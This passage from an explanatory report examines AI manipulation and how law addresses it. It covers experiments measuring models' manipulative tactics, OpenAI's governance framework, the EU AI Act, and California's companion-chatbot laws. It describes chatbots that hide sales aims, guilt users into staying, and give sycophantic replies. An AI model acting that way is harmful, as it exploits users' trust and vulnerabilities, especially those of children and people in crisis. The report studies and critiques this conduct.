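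In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was instructed not to deceive. These rates are rough because another model did the counting, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Fewer people changed their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more did when it blamed an outside group. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

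The studies weaken the argument that nobody can test for manipulation before release, but they also show why testing is difficult. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and a model's success on one topic was a poor predictor of its success on another. The researchers also could not ethically cause serious harm, which is what the threshold covers. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), Helen King of Google DeepMind warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

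### How European rules put manipulation back on OpenAI's list

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. OpenAI therefore had to address manipulation again.

It did so in 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. The document defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives election interference and influence operations as examples. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing ability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

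Monitoring has some merit, because nobody can tell from a persuasive paragraph whether it will reach one voter or a million, or whether the reader is in a crisis. But monitoring finds a harm only after it has started, and only if the company looks for the right thing. For example, OpenAI's figures on return visits did not show that the flattering ChatGPT was bad for people.

OpenAI also uses a much lower bar here than in its own framework. The definition used here includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But a thousand separate frauds, or suicides in different cities, would not obviously count as a single incident, however great the total, so the definition can miss harm that happens to one person at a time.

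OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework still does not list persuasion, although OpenAI includes it in the list of risks it keeps for regulators.

### Would European law ban the bookseller and the clingy companion?

The Code concerns how developers manage risks, while Article 5 of the AI Act forbids certain uses of AI, including manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues describe the article as covering subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". It therefore matters what technique a chatbot uses, whether the technique causes the outcome, and how bad the outcome is.

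The table applies them to the bookshop chatbot instructed to hide its sales pitch, and to a companion that says it will be hurt if the user leaves.

| Question | Covert bookseller | Companion that uses guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Is the technique manipulative? | Probably. The chatbot hides its aim and describes the other books less favourably. | Probably. A program claims to suffer, although the user can see that it is applying pressure. |
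| Does it bring about the outcome? | Yes, for about half of those who pick a sponsored book. The rest would have picked one anyway. | Yes, but the average effect in the experiment was only 26 extra seconds. |
| Is the harm significant? | Very doubtful. The buyer gets a cheap book that is as good as the others. | Doubtful for most adults. More plausible for a child or someone in distress. |

Both chatbots would probably fall outside the ban because of the last question. Someone who says goodbye to a companion chatbot every evening and stays 26 seconds longer each time would spend less than three extra hours on it in a year, which is hard to call significant harm.

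The answer for the bookseller would change if its chatbot used the same methods to move someone's retirement savings into an unsuitable fund. The loss could be severe, and the investment study suggests that people are at least as easy to steer in investment decisions. A regulator would have a stronger case against the companion app if it pleaded with a 14-year-old at midnight, because a child's age is a vulnerability and lost sleep matters more for a child.

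It is less clear what to do about a small harm to very many people. If a shop with a million customers used the covert chatbot, about 200,000 more of them would pick a sponsored book. No customer would lose much, but publishers who didn't pay for sponsorship might. Akbulut and colleagues included minor harms in their research partly because these could add up to a large harm to society. They also count the manipulation itself as a harm, because it doesn't respect people's ability to decide for themselves. A law that covers only significant harm is easier to defend against the charge that it bans ordinary advertising, but it leaves most of the manipulation that experiments have measured to other rules.

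### What California requires of companion apps

Several places, including New York and China, now have laws specifically for companion apps. China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and California's first such law, SB 243, on 1 January 2026. The California law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect*. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover the covert bookseller. General-purpose assistants that remember their users are harder to classify.

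The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. From 2027 it must also report annually on these procedures and on how often it refers users to crisis services. Under the original law, it also had to remind users known to be under 18 every three hours that the chatbot was not human and that they should take a break, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*.

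California soon replaced the rules for minors with stricter ones. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, which includes "Adam's Law". The law is named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the settings that must apply to children by default. The app may not send push notifications. It also may not remember past conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. It must limit children to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings.

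An operator must also check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it admits children, it must assess the risks before it launches a new or substantially changed chatbot. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* reports that the law is the first in the US to require independent child safety audits of such companies, and that OpenAI supports it.

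### Warnings and inquiries so far

American officials have also relied on older laws. Forty-two state attorneys general warned AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" replies might break consumer protection and children's privacy laws, according to Mondaq. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots.

In November 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to sell its platform and its users' private chats at an auction set for 1 December. The chats come from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A buyer could learn from logs like these what makes each person lonely or afraid, and use that to sell them things.

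None of these steps is a fine or a court ruling, and none tests what the new companion laws mean. The attorneys general objected to a sale, not to the way the chatbots talk. The first annual reports under SB 243 may give officials more information, but they will cover crises rather than manipulation in general.

### Whether telling users is enough

A duty to disclose helps most when people are mistaken about who is talking, as with the studio's dating profiles or in a romance scam. But criminals are the least likely to obey a disclosure law.

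Most of the other cases don't depend on that mistake. People who talked to companion apps knew they were using software and still answered its pleas. The engineer who fell in love with Charlotte knew how language models work. Voters changed their views even though they knew an AI would try to persuade them, and labels on sponsored books made little difference to what shoppers chose. In all these cases, people were responding to the content of the conversation.

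A reminder after three hours would also have come too late to appear in either experiment. The political conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, and those in the companion experiment lasted at most 25.

Adam's Law addresses the causes more directly because it changes the product. Without push notifications, an app has one fewer way to bring a child back. A chatbot without memory would find it harder to build on a delusion from one week to the next, or to learn which users reward harmful replies. It is less clear that the time limits would help, because heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial were lonelier, but nobody knows how much of that the chatbot caused. A limit also doesn't prevent a dangerous reply in the first ten minutes. Adults normally get none of these protections.

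Lawmakers could also regulate the replies directly, for instance by requiring companion apps to accept a goodbye from users of any age without asking them to stay. Regulators would not need to prove significant harm or guess what the company intended. The rule would also be easy to enforce, since De Freitas and colleagues needed only a simulated user and 200 goodbyes per app to find out which apps would break it.
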